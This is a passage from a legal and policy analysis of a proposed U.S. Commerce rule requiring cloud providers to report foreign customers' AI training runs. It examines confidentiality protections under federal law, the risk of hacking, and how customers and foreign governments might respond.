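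Direct reporting would avoid that problem, because the Act restricts service providers but lets customers disclose their own information. BSA wanted customers to report only compute, but Commerce could also ask for training practices this way, and the provider would never see them. Of the four designs, only this one could protect customers from a rival provider while still giving the government the technical details. However, Commerce would have to trust the customer's answers and would find it hard to punish a foreign company for lying. The provider could refuse service to a customer that hadn't filed, but if it told Commerce about the missing form, it would again be disclosing a customer record.

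Certification would mostly help customers whose models don't qualify, since they could say so and reveal nothing else. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited as a precedent a television captioning rule that lets distributors rely on programmers' certificates unless they know or should know that the certificates are false. If the AI rule had the same exception, a provider couldn't rely on a denial from a customer renting 50,000 chips for what looked like a single training run.

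Limiting reports to countries of concern would exempt a startup in Paris but not one in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen company might also avoid being reported by renting through a business in another country, unless the rule was based on the customer's ultimate parent company, as the January 2026 export conditions are.

### Would customers move to foreign clouds?

SIIA predicted that foreign customers would "inevitably" choose non-American providers if American ones demanded this information. BSA, the Chamber and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition gave similar warnings. None of them cited a survey, a lost contract or an estimate of how many customers would leave because of the training report. SIIA did estimate a cost of $2.5 billion a year, but this was for identity checks. It calculated that figure by applying the share of revenue that American banks spent on such checks in 2019 to the cloud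 industry.

The concern extends beyond companies with something to sell. Feldgoise and Dohmen shared it when they advised Commerce to delay the AI reports, and Heim and colleagues thought oversight would need to be international to stop AI development from moving elsewhere. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody has been able to test them because no provider has ever had to file a training report.

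Some customers could leave much more easily than others. A large training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips working together. Export controls limit Chinese developers' access to such chips, and since November 2026 this has included access through foreign data centers. A French or Japanese developer has more choice of provider. It would have little reason to switch just to avoid reporting a compute total that its current provider can already estimate, but it might well switch to avoid describing its training practices. It would then have to trust a foreign provider, which might also build AI models and might have to answer to its own government.

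## What protects the information once the government has it

Once a provider filed its report, Commerce would hold the customer's training details. The reply to the trade secret objection is that federal confidentiality law would stop Commerce from disclosing them. BIS made this argument most clearly in September 2024, but about a different proposal, under which American AI developers would report on their own models. Neither the January proposal for cloud providers nor the statute behind it includes a promise of confidentiality.

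### The promise BIS made for another rule

The September proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would require American companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations or any very large computing cluster, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. BIS called this information "extremely sensitive" and said it would treat all of it as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defense.

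Section 705(d) (50 U.S.C. 4555(d)) covers information that the President deems confidential or for which the company supplying it requests confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose this information unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) delegates that decision to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

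This protection is strong, although the agency that collects the secrets also decides when it may release them. In comments on the rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS for more protection, including secure storage of the reports and an exemption from freedom of information requests. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that Anthropic also asked for secure handling, and that OpenAI wanted BIS to use the answers only to make sure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, opposed the rule altogether, partly because it thought the rule threatened proprietary business information.

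The cloud proposal rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has no confidentiality clause. BIS couldn't rely on the clause in the Defense Production Act, section 705(d), because it protects only information obtained under section 705. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, by contrast, keeps licence applications and related information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest. That provision probably covers the lists of remote users that exporters must now give BIS under the January 2026 rule, so those lists are better protected than the training report would have been.

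### The clause in Commerce's own regulations

Section 7.308 doesn't mention confidentiality. Elsewhere in the proposal, BIS would require providers to keep records made under the new rules from outsiders and from employees who don't need them. That requirement might give a customer some protection from the provider's own AI developers. But it wouldn't bind Commerce, and it is part of the customer identification rules, and Commerce could exempt a provider from those.

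An older clause in the same part of the regulations, Section 7.102 (*Confidentiality of information*), bars Commerce from publicly releasing non-public information filed with the Secretary "except to the extent required by law". The clause was written for Commerce's reviews of deals involving foreign information technology, but it covers any such information filed "under this part", which, read literally, includes training reports.

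The exceptions are broad. Commerce may disclose the information in court or administrative proceedings, to a congressional committee that requests it, to other American agencies and allied governments when national security requires it, and for "any other purpose authorized by law". Commerce may also disclose the information to third parties if "a party to a transaction" consents. The cloud provider is a party, so under this wording Commerce could share a customer's training details even if only the provider consented.

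Commerce has since moved the clause to section 791.102 and amended it. The current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of information* (2021), also lets the Secretary disclose information to the public or affected third parties to prevent imminent harm to national security or Americans' safety. The Secretary must first find that a related technology transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The cloud proposal would let Commerce review a provider's transactions for such risks after a compliance assessment, so a training report could fall under the new exception.

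If Commerce revived the training report, this clause would cover it only if Commerce put the rule in part 791. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, listed no cloud rules in its contents as of spring 2025, and a rule on connected vehicles had taken subpart D, where BIS had proposed to put them. Another subpart in the Code expressly makes confidentiality "subject to 15 CFR 791.102". Commerce could remove the doubt about section 7.308 by adding the same sentence.

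### The Trade Secrets Act

Commerce's staff would also be subject to the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), whether or not the clause applied. The Act makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose, without legal authority, information learned at work that relates to a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus. This list is much broader than the definition of a trade secret, and would cover a training run's chips and schedule as well as its methods. Offenders face up to a year in prison and must lose their jobs. The Act also covers a few kinds of outsiders, but not government contractors in general, whereas the ban in the Defense Production Act applies to any person.

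Only the government can prosecute violations of the Trade Secrets Act. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop a defense agency from releasing workforce reports that the carmaker had to file as a government contractor. The Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, to ask a court to review a decision to release their information.

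The Court also held that a regulation can authorize disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue that regulation. A customer could therefore argue that Commerce's list of exceptions doesn't override the criminal ban, because the emergency powers statute has no provision on releasing companies' information. Commerce would reply that it has to share some information to deal with the emergency. That is a good argument for giving a report to the Defense Department, but not for giving it to another company.

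### Freedom of information requests

Anyone, including a competitor, can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from a person or company. Lower courts used to treat information as confidential usually only if there was proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

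After this ruling, whether each reported item is a trade secret matters much less. A customer would only have to show that it keeps its compute total or its record of past breaches private, not what a competitor could do with them.

The missing assurance is a weakness because the Court did not decide whether one is necessary. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, Villasenor (2025) urged the government to give an express assurance whenever it requires companies to disclose AI trade secrets, so that the ruling clearly covers the information. But under 2019 Justice Department guidance, information can be confidential without an assurance if the agency gave no sign that it would publish the information. So Commerce could probably refuse a competitor's request for a training report.

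Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act usually does. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987) that the Act covers at least as much as the exemption, so officials generally can't release exempt information unless another law authorizes it.

A company can challenge a release only if it learns of it in time. Executive Order 12600 of 1987 requires agencies to notify the submitter before they release information that may be confidential, and to consider its objections. The submitter of a training report would be the cloud provider, which might object on the customer's behalf but would be harmed less by a release. The proposal does not require the provider to pass the notice on. Commerce's freedom of information rules also count those who supply information indirectly as submitters, so customers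 could argue that they should receive their own notice. A contract requiring the provider to forward any notice immediately would be safer than relying on that argument.

### Could a customer claim compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data on its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it between 1972 and 1978, when a statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted at other times, because the Trade Secrets Act by itself did not guarantee confidentiality. The law firm Baker Botts concludes that companies shouldn't assume the government will protect their information without an explicit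 assurance or a statute.

A customer would have trouble meeting this standard under section 7.308. It could point out that Monsanto chose to submit data to sell pesticides, whereas a cloud provider would have to report. The government could answer that the customer chose an American provider knowing about the rule.

Foreign customers would face two further obstacles. The Constitution protects foreigners' property in the United States, but the Federal Circuit has required foreigners whose property is abroad to show substantial voluntary connections to the United States before they can claim compensation. Renting tens of thousands of American chips might be enough. Foreigners can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large claims of this kind, only if their own governments allow Americans to bring similar claims. BIS addressed the whole question in one sentence, saying that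 the proposal had no takings implications, which is defensible as long as the information stays secret.

### What officials could still do with a report

These protections mainly restrict disclosure to outsiders and wouldn't stop Commerce from using a report. BIS also runs American export controls, including the Entity List of foreign companies. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to companies on it. A report that a company was training a model on 65,000 advanced chips could help BIS decide to add the company to the list. Treasury could use the same report when considering sanctions. Being listed or sanctioned could ruin a customer's business, even if no competitor learned its methods.

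Sharing reports is a greater risk to secrecy because it creates more copies. The proposal would have Commerce consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before restricting a foreign customer suspected of hacking. Congress could also get reports, since the freedom of information exemptions don't apply to it. The Constitution protects members who read confidential documents into the record. Allied governments could receive reports on national security grounds, so Commerce could lawfully send a Paris startup's training details to the British government even if the startup had British competitors.

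### Would the reports attract hackers?

The Consumer Technology Association warned that the proposal could "create a new target for foreign hackers". ITIF had a related concern about the identity documents that cloud companies would hold, not the government's files. Villasenor has made the strongest case about government files, though he was discussing developers' reports. He argued that a database of the measures protecting model weights would immediately become a prime target, and that hackers could use it to break into the companies. He cited the 2015 theft of 21.5 million people's records from the government's personnel office. The training report would include the same kind of information about security measures as the developers' reports.

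A past breach at Commerce supports the concern. In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, among others. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, found that the intrusion affected 22 organizations and more than 500 people and was preventable. The accounts were unclassified, and there is no public evidence that the hackers took companies' confidential filings. But the September 2024 proposal would have had developers email their first notifications to BIS. BIS left instructions for filing the cloud report for later.

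Two later breaches involved offices that hold companies' secrets. In December 2024 the Treasury disclosed that Chinese state hackers had entered its computers through a contractor's remote support software. CNN reported in January 2025 that they had breached the office that reviews foreign investments, which collects confidential details of deals. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, said intruders had accessed emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that the access had begun in 2023 and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY shared less information electronically with the regulator after learning of the breach.

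The banking case is the closest parallel, because companies had to give the regulator information that it then failed to protect. A stolen training schedule would soon be out of date, but a description of how the developer protects its weights could stay useful for years. Commerce could reduce the danger considerably by not collecting that description.

### The 2021 request for chip data

Commerce has asked foreign technology companies for secrets before. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, it sent chip makers and buyers a questionnaire about their inventories, production and delivery times. It also asked makers to name the three largest customers for each product and give each customer's share of that product's sales. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had other tools if companies didn't cooperate.

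Companies in Taiwan and South Korea resisted, mainly to protect their customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said it would not disclose sensitive customer information, and it left data on specific customers out of the response it filed by the November deadline. Samsung and SK Hynix also responded, reportedly without confidential customer details. Commerce let companies file confidential versions alongside public ones. It received more than 150 responses and published combined findings in January 2022. Among them was that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

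There is no documented leak of the confidential answers. This is mildly reassuring about Commerce's staff, but spies rarely disclose what they steal. The companies had also withheld much of what they most wanted to protect, which Section 7.308 would not allow them to do.

### Would other governments demand the same?

The Consumer Technology Association also feared that foreign governments would follow the American precedent. ITIF expected retaliation against American cloud providers instead. It compared the rule to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators demand data that American providers store abroad. According to ITIF, France and other EU countries have used that law to justify rules that disadvantage American technology companies.

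Neither prediction has been tested, but some governments already require similar information for their own reasons. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including American companies that offer such models in Europe, to document their training methods and compute and give the documents to EU regulators on request. European negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, before Commerce published its proposal, so they weren't copying it.

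The American rule could have more influence on governments that haven't yet decided what to collect. Villasenor notes that foreign policymakers may care less than American ones about damage to American companies' trade secrets. The EU's law at least requires its officials to keep trade secrets confidential. If another government demanded training details without promising to keep them confidential, the United States would find it hard to object while section 7.308 made no such promise to foreign customers.
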